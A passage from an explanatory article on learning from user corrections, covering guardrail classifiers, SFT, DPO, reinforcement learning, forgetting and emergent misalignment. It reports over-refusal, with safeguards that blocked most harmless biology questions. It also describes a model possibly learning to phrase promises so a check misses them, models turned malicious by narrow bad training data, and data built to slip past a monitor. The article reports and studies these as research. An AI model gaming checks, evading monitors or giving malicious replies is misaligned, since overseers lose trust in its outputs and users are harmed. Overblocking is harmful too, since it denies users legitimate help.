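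Anthropic also reports an 87% drop in refusals, but this compares 0.05% with the 0.38 percentage points from the 2025 study. In Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison, refusals fell by about a third. The 0.05% rate is still low, at 500 refusals per million requests, including justified ones.

A shop that rents its model usually can't build a probe, because it has no access to the activations. It can still copy the two stages. For example, it can use a keyword rule to find every reply that mentions money or returns, and send only those to a slower, more careful check.

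A cautious threshold can make a model much less useful, as happened with Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, to be more confident of catching the harmful ones. At launch, the checks blocked almost all biology questions. Fable 5 scored 55.56% on a graduate-level science test with its safeguards active, down from 93.18%, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

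Moving the threshold would only have reduced wrongful blocks by letting more faults through. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a better fix. With advice from experts, the company rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, then produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, about 85% fewer biology requests fell back to the weaker model. The company says the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests, but it gives no catch rate, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from more accurate classification and how much from a looser check.

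### gpt-oss-safeguard

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that anyone can download and run. It takes a written policy and a text, and returns a judgment with its reasoning. If the shop extends its refund period from 30 to 45 days, it changes one number in the policy, and the model checks the next reply against the new rule. Organizations can also share policies. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (March 2026) offered ready-made policies for services with teenage users.

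OpenAI recommends the model for policies that change quickly and for developers who have too few examples to train a classifier. An organization with a few hundred corrections likely has too few. OpenAI says a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate. Reading a policy for every text also takes a lot of computing. In some of OpenAI's launches, this kind of safety reasoning took up to 16% of all computing, and the company often uses small classifiers to decide which texts need it.

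OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) tested the larger version on several policies at once and counted an answer as right only if the model judged every policy correctly. The larger version scored 46.3%, compared with 43.2% for the general-purpose model gpt-5-thinking and 52.2% for OpenAI's internal tool.

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder independent test. Models read a conversation and a policy, and had to name exactly the rules that the conversation broke. When no rule depended on another, with about 16 rules to a policy, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard got the whole list right in 38.6% of cases. When the researchers added exceptions and conditions, which brought the average to about 29 rules, its score fell to 2.0%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell from 54.0% to 35.3%.

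The test is stricter than the shop needs. If a reply breaks six rules and the check finds five, the check fails the test, but the shop would still stop the reply. The drop is still worrying, because "unless the returns team has approved it" is the kind of exception that caused trouble.

gpt-oss-safeguard did better when Zhang and colleagues asked about one rule at a time and supplied the parts of the policy that affected it. It got 46.5% of the lists right with independent rules and 42.3% with exceptions and conditions. The developer has to organize the policy this way in advance and run a separate check for each rule, which is practical for a handful of serious faults but not for a whole style guide.

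Even with simple rules, models often reacted to a keyword regardless of who had said it or whether the sentence negated it. A check for refund promises could therefore flag "We can't promise a refund." The shop should include that sentence in its policy as an example of what is allowed.

### When the fault stays in the model

The main objection to guardrails is that the assistant still writes "you'll get your money" as often as before. Customers will see it again if the check fails or the shop uses the same assistant in a new app without the check. Wrongful flags also add up. If the shop adds a new check after every correction, and each of 20 checks independently flags 0.5% of good answers, together they will flag almost 10%.

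Defenders reply that flagged cases can supply later training data, since a person who rewrites a flagged reply produces a corrected text. The check protects customers until the model improves and can stay in place afterwards. Their reply is good as long as people confirm the flags first, because 84% of the flags are wrong in the base-rate example. The developer should also avoid rewarding the model for passing the check. Otherwise the assistant could learn to phrase its promises in ways the check misses, as can happen with a reward model, and the shop would lose its independent safeguard.

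Training only on flagged cases would also leave out the faults the check missed. In the example, these are 50 of the 994,055 unflagged answers, or about one in 20,000, so a reviewer reading these answers at random would almost never find one. Answers that scored just below the threshold and customer complaints are better places to look.

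## What each method learns from the same corrections

The kettle correction is most useful if it also improves the reply to the next customer, who may ask about a toaster or a gift card. The methods differ in how many corrections they need and how well they generalize to new cases. Databricks' product improved a lot after 32 comments, while most studies of SFT and preference learning use thousands of examples. But these numbers come from different tasks, so studies that compare methods on the same task are better evidence.

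### Full and partial edits

Misra and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of SFT and DPO on edits. They reused CIPHER's two tasks, summarizing articles and writing emails for a user with hidden preferences. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote the drafts, and a larger one, Qwen3 32B, simulated the user and edited the drafts.

There were two kinds of simulated users. Full editors changed each draft to satisfy every preference on their list, while partial editors picked only some of the preferences to apply each time. Each kind edited 20,000 summaries and 10,000 emails.

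The researchers trained Llama on each set of edits, then had it write 200 new texts for a full editor to correct. They measured how much editing each text needed by dividing the edit distance by the length of the draft. A value of 0.5 means about one change for every two words. The value can exceed 1 because the editor may add more words than the draft contained.

The paper also derives what to expect from each method. SFT learns to write what the user would have written after editing. Let γ be the smallest chance that an edit turns a draft into the ideal text. Then, under the paper's assumptions,

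distance from the ideal after editing ≤ (1 − γ) × distance before editing

where distance means how much the probabilities of possible texts differ from those of an ideal model. If γ is 0.9, at most a tenth of the distance remains. If γ is 0.1, nine tenths may remain, and collecting more edits of the same model's drafts won't help, because SFT will only imitate the partial edits more exactly. Editing the newly trained model's drafts and training again does help. With γ = 0.3, five such rounds would leave at most 0.7⁵, or 17%, if each round had enough data.

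DPO learns which changes improve a text, rather than learning to imitate the edited text. Suppose one reviewer fixes the refund period, another removes the promise and a third adds an apology. Each pair of original and edited replies marks one change as an improvement, and the model can learn to combine all three in a reply that no reviewer wrote. This requires that users' edits improve texts more often than they make them worse. The pairs must also cover the kinds of text that the trained model might write, or training can make it more likely to write bad text of a kind that no pair marks as worse.

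According to the theory, the number of corrections each method needs grows with 1/ε², where ε is the error that more data can still remove. Halving that error takes about four times as many corrections.

| Method | Summaries, full edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, full edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SFT | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
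| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| DPO with the SFT loss added | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the three trained models during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

*Average edit cost on new texts. Lower is better.*

SFT behaved as the theory predicts. On summaries, it cut the cost nearly in half when trained on full edits but hardly at all when trained on partial ones. DPO did no worse with partial edits than with full ones.

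It is less clear which method works better. DPO beat SFT on emails even with full edits. Its lead on summaries with partial edits (0.83 against 0.93) was smaller than the variation between SFT training runs, and it disappeared when a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, simulated the user in the test (0.78 against 0.77).

DPO also failed on summaries with full edits, where the user had to change more than with no training. The DPO models tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, even though the researchers cut off any text that began repeating. Adding the SFT loss reduced the edit cost from 1.08 to 0.21, so DPO alone may have made the corrected texts less likely along with the drafts. The paper doesn't test this explanation, and the models trained on both losses also tended to repeat themselves.

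The last row of the table keeps all three trained models and learns which to use. For each request, the system picks the model with the lowest value of

average edit cost so far − α√(log t / N)

where t is the number of requests so far, N is how often the system has used that model, and α is a constant. The second term favors models that the system has rarely tried. In its worst setting, this approach cost 0.16 more than the best method there, as did adding the SFT loss. The figures for SFT and DPO alone were 0.58 and 0.87. A team that doesn't know how thorough its reviewers are should therefore combine the two kinds of training. However, 10,000 edits is more than many teams will have, and the study didn't test smaller amounts.

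### Written feedback from an expert

In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) studied how to get the most from an expert who can judge drafts in detail but has no time to rewrite them. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments in AI alignment. A stronger Claude model stood in for the expert, writing a detailed assessment of each text and scoring it out of 100.

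They first trained each model directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 assessments. This raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. They then measured how much of that gain cheaper methods could recover:

gap recovered = (score after the method − starting score) / (score after direct training − starting score)

Most of the cheaper methods used a weaker model as the grader during reinforcement learning. The table shows the best results for each way of using the expert.

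| Use of the expert's feedback | Gap recovered, stories (Qwen3-8B) | Gap recovered, plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the prompt for the task | 0% | 25% |
| Train against the weak grader and use the expert only to decide when to stop | 8% | 39% |
| Add rubrics based on the feedback to the weak grader's prompt | 35%, with 50 times fewer assessments | 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tune the weak grader on the feedback | 80% with up to 20 times fewer, 100% with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

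In the last method, the researchers repeatedly collected scores and written comments on the model's latest outputs and retrained the grader on them. The comments were essential. When the grader was trained only on scores, the model over-optimized against it within 200 steps in every round, even when the grader had as much data as in the most thorough version of the method. A grader trained only on comments did as well as one trained on both. Asking reviewers for a sentence of explanation may therefore help more than asking for a score out of ten.

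When writing prompts for the grader, Ye and Benton also tried choosing which outputs the expert should assess. Picking outputs on which the grader was unsure, or disagreed with the expert, worked no better than picking at random.

The comparison with prompt optimization is less even than the table suggests. Prompt optimization used hundreds to thousands of assessments, while even the lighter version of fine-tuning for Haiku started with 3,000 and added 1,500 in each later round. The researchers also ran each method only once or twice. They didn't run SFT on texts that the expert had rewritten, so the study can't show whether a comment is more useful than a correction.

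### When a better prompt is enough

With the same model, Qwen3 8B, GEPA beat reinforcement learning on five of six tasks. Agrawal and colleagues report that on four of those tasks, GEPA needed only 6 to 179 training runs to match the best validation score that reinforcement learning reached with 24,000. But the same approach did not improve Qwen's short stories.

One likely reason is how much the starting prompt left out. For questions that need several documents, one part of the system had to write a second search query. Its starting prompt contained only an instruction to write a query from the question and a summary of the first results. GEPA's new prompt for GPT-4.1 Mini added that the second search should find documents the first one had missed. The model could already write a search query, but it hadn't been given the purpose of this one. A request for a short story doesn't need that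 kind of explanation, and telling a small model what makes a story good doesn't give it the skill to write one.

The feedback also differed. GEPA's feedback functions could list exactly which requirements an answer failed, whereas the expert's opinion of a story is harder to turn into a rule. Advice that improves a ghost story may make a comedy worse.

More corrections help only if they require similar instructions. Gao and colleagues found in *p1* that adding cases made good prompts harder to recognize on competition mathematics but not on IFBench. Fifty corrections about broken promises should therefore be more useful than fifty about unrelated faults.

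A developer who can train the model can use both methods. In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) alternated between them. They used GEPA to write several prompts for the current model, trained the model with those prompts for six steps of reinforcement learning, and then repeated the cycle.

| Task | Reduction in training steps needed to match reinforcement learning's best score | Estimated ceiling, reinforcement learning alone | Estimated ceiling, both methods |
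|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the output of code | 3.0 times fewer | 43.0% | 47.4% |
| Mathematics | 1.4 times fewer | 46.4% | 49.2% |
| Checking claims against documents | 3.0 times fewer | 17.3% | 25.0% |

Tiwari and colleagues estimated the ceilings by fitting curves to the results, so the ceilings are less certain than the savings in training steps. Those savings don't include the extra runs GEPA needs to test its prompts.

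### Whether SFT only memorizes

Many developers believe that SFT memorizes its examples while reinforcement learning finds rules that work elsewhere. If that were true, SFT on the refund correction would help with kettles and little else. The claim comes from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, in which Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 11 billion weights on two tasks and then changed the tasks' rules.

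In the first task, a card game, the model had to combine the values of four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the second task, the model followed directions through a city. It trained with compass directions such as "north" and was tested with "left" and "right". The input always included the rules that applied.

| Task with changed rules (text version) | Before further training | After reinforcement learning | After SFT |
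|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, games solved | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Navigation, correct steps | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced the failure and found its cause using the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. When a model trained on the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right" was told to use the numbers 1 to 4 instead, its success rate fell to nearly zero. The researchers then gave it the new instructions but scored its answers by the old commands, and it did almost as well as on the original puzzle. The model could still solve the puzzle but ignored the change of commands, because the commands had been the same in every training example.

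The problem went away when each example used four random words as its commands and the prompt stated their meaning. The model then learned to follow the instructions and did well with commands it had never seen. Harder puzzles, with larger grids or more boxes, also required training examples that showed the reasoning. With both changes, SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning on these tasks.

A shop could easily make the same mistake. Suppose every training example includes the returns policy, and both the policy and the corrected reply always give 30 days. The model can lower its loss by memorizing "30" without reading the policy, and may keep saying it after the shop extends the period to 45 days. Adding copies of some examples that use other periods in both the policy and the reply would teach the model to look up the number.

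Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, found another unfairness in the usual comparison. When they trained a model on mathematics questions, reinforcement learning used eight of the model's own answers to each question, while SFT used one. Reinforcement learning raised the average score on other kinds of reasoning from 33.8 to 43.8, and SFT on about 15,000 answers did worse. SFT came close with 39,000 correct answers, as many as reinforcement learning had used. It caught up when they added 98,000 incorrect answers to match reinforcement learning's total, perhaps because many of those answers still contained useful steps.

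Hou and colleagues attribute the effect of dataset size to variety, since larger datasets included more of the rare ways to solve a problem. The source of the answers also mattered. With one answer per question, the model gained more general skill from answers by a version of itself trained with reinforcement learning than from a stronger model's answers, and a 70/30 mixture of the two did better than either alone. With the full 138,000 answers, a 90/10 mixture beat reinforcement learning itself.

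Results can also mislead when training is short. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained models on about 20,000 worked mathematics solutions. After one pass through the data, some skills outside mathematics were worse, but after eight passes several of these had risen above their starting level. Repetition also made up for a small dataset. With the same number of training steps, eight passes through 2,500 solutions gave 51.7% on a coding test, compared with 45.4% for one pass through 20,000. Eight passes through all 20,000, with larger batches, gave 55.1%.

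Quality still mattered in the same study, where training Qwen3-14B on a set of poor solutions cut its coding score from 37.5% to 20.4%. These solutions contained long chains of reasoning or mathematical steps, so eight passes may not suit short customer service replies.

These studies refute the claim that SFT can only memorize. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of this research, also suggests that poor generalization may come from unfavorable training conditions. The dispute is less settled for models that work with images. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) still treats reinforcement learning's advantage in these models as real and tries to narrow it by filtering the SFT data.

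But the successful SFT runs used data that a shop's reviewers can't supply. Lin and colleagues took their reasoning examples from a model that had already learned each task through reinforcement learning, and most of the answers in Hou and colleagues' best mixture had a similar origin, so SFT was passing on what reinforcement learning had found. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own practice answers and needs only a way to score them. Matching the amount of data makes the comparison fairer, but it removes this practical advantage of reinforcement learning, which matters when each SFT example takes a reviewer several minutes.

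That advantage depends on how answers are scored. A program could check each answer in these experiments, but scoring a refund reply requires a reward model or a rubric, which the language model can learn to exploit. So the card game results don't show that RLHF would generalize from 500 corrected replies.

### Learning from the prompt or from the weights

A model can also fail to draw simple conclusions from what it learned in training, even when it would draw them easily from the same text in its prompt. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on invented facts or put the facts in its prompt, then asked questions that required an inference.

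Some of the facts described fictional celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington", the director of a film. After fine-tuning on sentences that gave the name first, the model almost never picked the right name when it saw only the description. With the same sentences in its prompt, it was nearly always right. The model also did better with prompting than with fine-tuning when it had to combine two facts, such as inferring that all troff are yomp from "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon".

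The same kind of failure could occur with the refund policy. A model trained on replies that say "you can request a refund within 30 days" may repeat the sentence correctly but still tell a customer on day 40 to send the item back. With the policy in its prompt, it is more likely to apply the 30-day limit to that customer's request.

Lampinen and colleagues also found a way to improve fine-tuning. They put the training data in a model's prompt, asked it to write out rephrasings, reversals and other conclusions, and added these to the training set. Fine-tuning on the larger set did about as well as putting the data in the prompt on the celebrity questions, and better in several other tests. From the kettle correction and its comment, a model could write replies about toasters, late requests and refunds that the returns team has already approved. A reviewer should check these replies before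 training so that wrong inferences don't become part of the data.

The prompt didn't do better in every comparison. Neither method did well when the model had only an item's category and had to infer the rest. Long prompts also caused interference, so the researchers used only an eighth of the documents for the largest datasets.

In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) reached a different result with invented languages. They gave 18 models up to 1,024 strings of symbols that followed a hidden grammar, either as training data or in the prompt. They tested whether each model gave new valid strings a higher probability than strings with small errors. Fine-tuning was usually better at recognizing new strings from the same language, and the two methods did equally well on strings from related languages. Learning from the prompt also varied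 much more between models.

The two studies are compatible because they test different things. Lampinen and colleagues mostly tested conclusions drawn from stated facts, while Ghosh and colleagues tested a pattern that a model can only learn from many examples. A refund period is a stated fact, and a model can more easily work out its consequences when the fact is in the prompt. A shop's tone is more like a grammar, because reviewers may apply it consistently in hundreds of replies without being able to describe it fully. Those replies give a model more to learn from than an instruction would.

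### How noisy real feedback is

Real corrections are messier than the data in most of these experiments. Many apply to only one user, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues found, or contain facts the model never received, as Jeong and colleagues found. Jin and colleagues gained little from users' conversations until they filtered the data for quality.

Noise affects the methods differently. Suppose a share e of preference pairs point the wrong way at random. Each wrong pair cancels a right one, which leaves a net signal of 1 − 2e. The number of pairs needed for the same accuracy then grows by a factor of roughly

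1 / (1 − 2e)²

The shop needs about 1.6 times as many pairs if 10% of them are wrong, 4 times as many if 25% are wrong, and 25 times as many if 40% are wrong.

SFT instead reproduces errors about as often as they appear in the corrections. If a quarter of the corrected replies mention an inspection date that only the reviewer knew, the model learns to invent a date in about a quarter of similar replies, however many corrections the shop collects. Likewise, if half the reviewers add an apology and the other half delete it, their preference pairs cancel, but a model trained with SFT learns to apologize about half the time.

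A simulated expert can be noisy too. In the story-writing experiment, Ye and Benton found that repeated scores for the same task had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points out of 100. Averaging 100 independent scores would reduce that to half a point or less. But averaging can't remove some of the errors people make. If most reviewers prefer long replies, a thousand of their judgments will favor length more reliably than ten.

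Much of this remains untested because the reviewers were simulated. Misra and colleagues' simulated users worked from written lists of preferences. The partial editors skipped items on the list, but the researchers didn't simulate people who make a good text worse, change their minds or approve a draft without reading it. They left testing with human users to future work. Ye and Benton also say their simulated expert simplifies real experts' preferences.

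The gains were much smaller in the studies of translations and clinical notes, where people made the edits. Those studies used different measures and far fewer corrections, so noise is only one possible explanation.

An organization can measure how much its corrections improve a model by training separate versions on 250, 500 and 1,000 of them, then having reviewers edit new drafts from each version without knowing which one produced them. If reviewers edit drafts from the 1,000-correction version almost as much as drafts from the 500-correction version, removing bad corrections or asking people to explain their corrections will probably help more than collecting another thousand.

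## What else changes when one fault is corrected

No method guarantees that correcting a refund reply will change only refund replies. The model uses the same weights to discuss refunds, compare frying pans and refuse dangerous requests, so training that fixes one can damage the others. An instruction in the system prompt doesn't change the weights, but the model processes it in every conversation, including those unrelated to refunds. Developers call a loss of quality elsewhere a regression.

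### How much a model forgets in training

Training a model on a new task often makes it worse at old ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much a model forgets under SFT and under reinforcement learning. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, with the same prompts for both methods, and then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks.

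Such a comparison depends heavily on the training settings, because an SFT run that changes the model only slightly forgets little but also learns little. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best old-task scores among models that did equally well on the new task. As models improved on the new task, their old-task scores barely changed with reinforcement learning but fell with SFT. The drop was sharpest when the new task was mathematics, where even a small gain came with a large loss on the old tasks.

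Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same pattern in larger models. Their SFT examples came from a model with 70 billion parameters. The tests of other skills included two safety benchmarks.

| Model and training task | Gain with SFT | Loss elsewhere with SFT | Gain with reinforcement learning | Loss elsewhere with reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
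| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

*Percentage points. A negative loss is a small improvement.*

SFT taught both models to follow instructions better than reinforcement learning did, but it also caused more forgetting. A lower learning rate, which makes each training step smaller, reduced the forgetting, but the model then usually failed to reach the same score on the new task, even after more passes through the data.

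Both studies used reinforcement learning with answers that a program could check, so they don't show that RLHF, with its risk of over-optimization, is equally harmless.

### Why staying close to the original model helps

Shenfeld and colleagues explain the difference by how far the trained model ends up from the original, measured by KL divergence on the new task's inputs. They tested this on a small network trained to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a right answer for a picture of an even digit, so "0" was correct for a picture of a 4. With reinforcement learning, the network could settle on the right answers that were already likely, while with SFT it had to copy whatever mix of right answers the training data contained. Distance from the original network explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about an older task, recognizing clothes. In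 the language models, distance explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

A refund question also has many right answers. Suppose 40% of the assistant's replies already give the right period and promise nothing. If training keeps those replies in their original proportions and removes the rest, the KL divergence from the original model is −log 0.4, or about 0.9. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that this is the lowest divergence possible for a model that gets every reply right. If the model instead always gave the reviewer's exact words, the divergence would equal the whole loss on that reply, which is 12.0 + 3.8 = 15.8 for the 40-token reply in the earlier SFT example. Training on the reviewer's reply rarely goes that far, but it moves the model in that direction.

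The choice of training text seems to matter more than the algorithm. In the digit experiment, SFT caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when its training data were the correct answers closest to the network's own. On science questions, SimPO, a relative of DPO, caused about as much forgetting as SFT when both the good and bad answers came from other models. So turning corrections into preference pairs probably isn't enough alone to prevent forgetting, although the worse reply in an edited pair does come from the model being trained.

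Later studies support the advice to use the model's own text but cast doubt on KL divergence as a precise measure. Chen and colleagues found that KL divergence wasn't always linked to forgetting. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), larger divergence was associated with more forgetting on one set of new facts and often with less on another, though each comparison had only six runs.

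Chen and colleagues also found that SFT caused little or no forgetting when the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data and was trained only on the correct ones. This method performed as well as ordinary SFT on the new task. Generating the answers only once, before training, wasn't enough. A company could do something similar by having the current model revise its replies in line with reviewers' comments before each pass.

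Mixing in old examples is even simpler. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses a simplified mathematical model in which SFT on new data alone eventually erases the old behaviour, while a training set with a share λ of old examples preserves a share λ of it. The shop already has suitable examples in the replies about pans and deliveries that reviewers left unchanged.

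### When reinforcement learning forgets too

An organization that trains on a new batch of corrections every month changes its model many times. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models that read both images and text on five tasks in turn, including navigation and financial charts. For a model with 4 billion weights, the average score on outside benchmarks fell from 59.5 to 44.9 with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and to 53.1 with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, which was a smaller but still serious loss.

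Adding a KL penalty didn't reliably help, because it measured distance only on the current task's inputs. Luo and colleagues prove that closeness on the old task's inputs is what protects the old task. If scores run from 0 to 1, the average old-task score can fall by at most

√(H × D / 2)

where H is the maximum number of tokens in a reply and D is the average KL divergence per token on the old task. With H = 100 and D = 0.0002, the score can't fall by more than 0.1. Staying close on refund questions may therefore protect replies about deliveries, which are similar, but says little about how the model handles a medical emergency.

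Luo and colleagues reduced forgetting by penalizing changes to the weights that had moved most during earlier tasks. The average outside score then rose to 64.3, above its starting value.

The order of training may matter too. Many models have already been trained with reinforcement learning by the time a customer fine-tunes them. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) reports that SFT changes the weights much more than reinforcement learning does, and suggests that SFT can therefore overwrite what the model learned from reinforcement learning. This explanation is uncertain, because Shenfeld and colleagues found that the size of the weight change predicted forgetting poorly.

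### When narrow bad data causes broad misbehaviour

Training can also add unwanted behaviour. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious replies to questions unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced this at OpenAI and got the same effect from wrong advice in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. If a user wanted to make money quickly, such a model might suggest selling counterfeit goods. On 44 test questions, about 18% of replies were misaligned after training on insecure code, and about 60% after training on subtly wrong health advice. Training on correct answers in the same fields did not cause misalignment. Reinforcement learning did when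 the grader rewarded wrong answers, so indirect methods carry the risk too.

To find the cause, Wang and colleagues compared the models' activations before and after training. One pattern, which they call the "toxic persona", is usually active in text by morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Their explanation is that a model learns many kinds of characters from its original training text. Making the model more like a character who gives bad advice is one way to make the wrong answers more likely, and it also makes the character's other behavior more likely.

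Researchers dispute how often this happens. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that Betley and colleagues' misalignment rate was 20% on eight questions chosen after the fact, but only 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code, and only two, both with more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned in both of their runs. The misalignment also came late. On average, the affected models had learned 93% of the coding task by their last checkpoint before it appeared, so stopping early would have prevented most of the harm.

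However, small models can also become misaligned. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that a model with 7 billion weights gave misaligned replies more than 40% of the time after training on wrong advice. The type of data probably explains much of the difference, since wrong advice also had a stronger effect than insecure code in the OpenAI experiments.

Wrong answers don't have to be harmful to cause misalignment. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, trained a model with 27 billion weights on wrong answers about arithmetic, trivia, cooking and sports, sorted by how wrong they were. When the training answers were about arithmetic, misaligned replies to unrelated questions rose from 4% with the mildest errors to over 60% with the worst. Wang and colleagues had found slightly more misalignment from subtle errors than from obvious ones, but they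 counted absurd replies as incoherent instead of misaligned, which may account for some of the disagreement.

After this training, the model wrote wrong answers but still gave the true ones a higher probability in multiple-choice questions. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suspect that this inconsistency causes the misalignment. They tested this by training models on single false facts about recent events. Some training sets came from instructions to assert the false fact, and others described a consistent world in which it was true. The consistent-world sets caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. Models that still represented the true fact more strongly internally also tended to be more misaligned. This is a correlation, and one fact didn't fit the pattern, but it suggests that a true update could also cause misalignment if it contradicts what the model already learned.

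Screening for harmful content catches very little of this data. The safety classifier Llama Guard flagged at most 2.2% of any false-fact dataset. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, October 2026) reported that training data can pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production and still make a small research model misaligned. A Claude model wrote that data to have this effect and had many attempts, so an ordinary batch of corrections is much less likely to do the same by accident.

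### What a batch of careless corrections could do

Careless corrections will most likely make the assistant give more wrong answers on the same subject. Broad misbehaviour seems to require a lot of bad data. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers, misalignment appeared once about 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code answers were wrong. Training on ordinary human-written data caused broad misalignment only in models that had become slightly incoherent or were already slightly misaligned.

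Few review teams get a quarter of their corrections wrong, but the errors may be concentrated. A reviewer with an old copy of the returns policy could get every refund correction wrong, and refunds might make up most of the batch. If the model's input contains the current policy, SFT on those corrections would teach the model to contradict it. This case resembles the experiments on false facts, but they didn't test it. Checking corrected replies against the documents stored with them would catch such errors, while a filter for harmful content would miss them.

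The developer can rule out a high error rate by checking a random sample of the corrections. If 5% of the corrections are wrong, the chance that a sample of 60 contains no wrong ones is 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%, so finding none is good evidence that the rate is below 5%. This threshold matters because the toxic persona pattern in the OpenAI experiments became more active with as little as 5% bad data, before any misaligned replies appeared. A separate sample for each reviewer and subject is better, because an overall average can hide one careless reviewer.

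Adding good examples can help, but it doesn't always work. Wang and colleagues almost completely removed the misalignment caused by insecure code by training on about 120 correct code answers. But Villegas-Suarez and colleagues cite other research in which harmless training only hid the misbehaviour from general tests, and it returned on prompts that resembled the bad data. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found that clean examples can strengthen the effect of deliberately poisoned ones. If a model has already been trained on a bad batch, restoring the earlier version and retraining without that batch is safer than trying to repair the model with more training.

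### How a reward for one personality spread goblins

A reward can have side effects even when nobody has made a factual mistake. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives a clear example. ChatGPT offered several personalities, including "Nerdy", whose system prompt asked for playful language. OpenAI trained its models with a reward for this personality, and the reward happened to give higher scores to metaphors about goblins and other creatures.

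The first signs came in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, when users complained that the model spoke to them in an oddly familiar way. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in a check of the model's verbal habits. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%, and "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't seem alarming at the time.

The habit became much stronger with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI traced it to the Nerdy personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Such mentions were therefore about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others. OpenAI then used its coding agent, Codex, to compare training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The Nerdy reward tended to score the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

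OpenAI had applied this reward only to examples with the Nerdy prompt, yet a third of the goblin mentions appeared in responses without it. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. For example, if the rate doubled from 4% to 8% in Nerdy samples, it might also double from 0.05% to 0.1% in the others.

OpenAI trains later models partly on text that earlier models wrote, and some of that text now mentioned goblins. SFT on it made the word even more likely, so the next round of outputs could mention goblins more often. GPT-5.5's SFT data had many examples with goblins and gremlins, and the researchers also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

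OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. To fix training, it removed the reward that favored mentions of creatures and filtered creature words out of the training data. The filter required some judgment because most mentions of frogs turned out to be legitimate. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the researchers found the cause, and it mentioned goblins even more than GPT-5.4 did, even though OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with it. As a stopgap, the company added an instruction against goblins to the prompt in Codex, which suppressed the habit in that product but didn't remove it from the weights.

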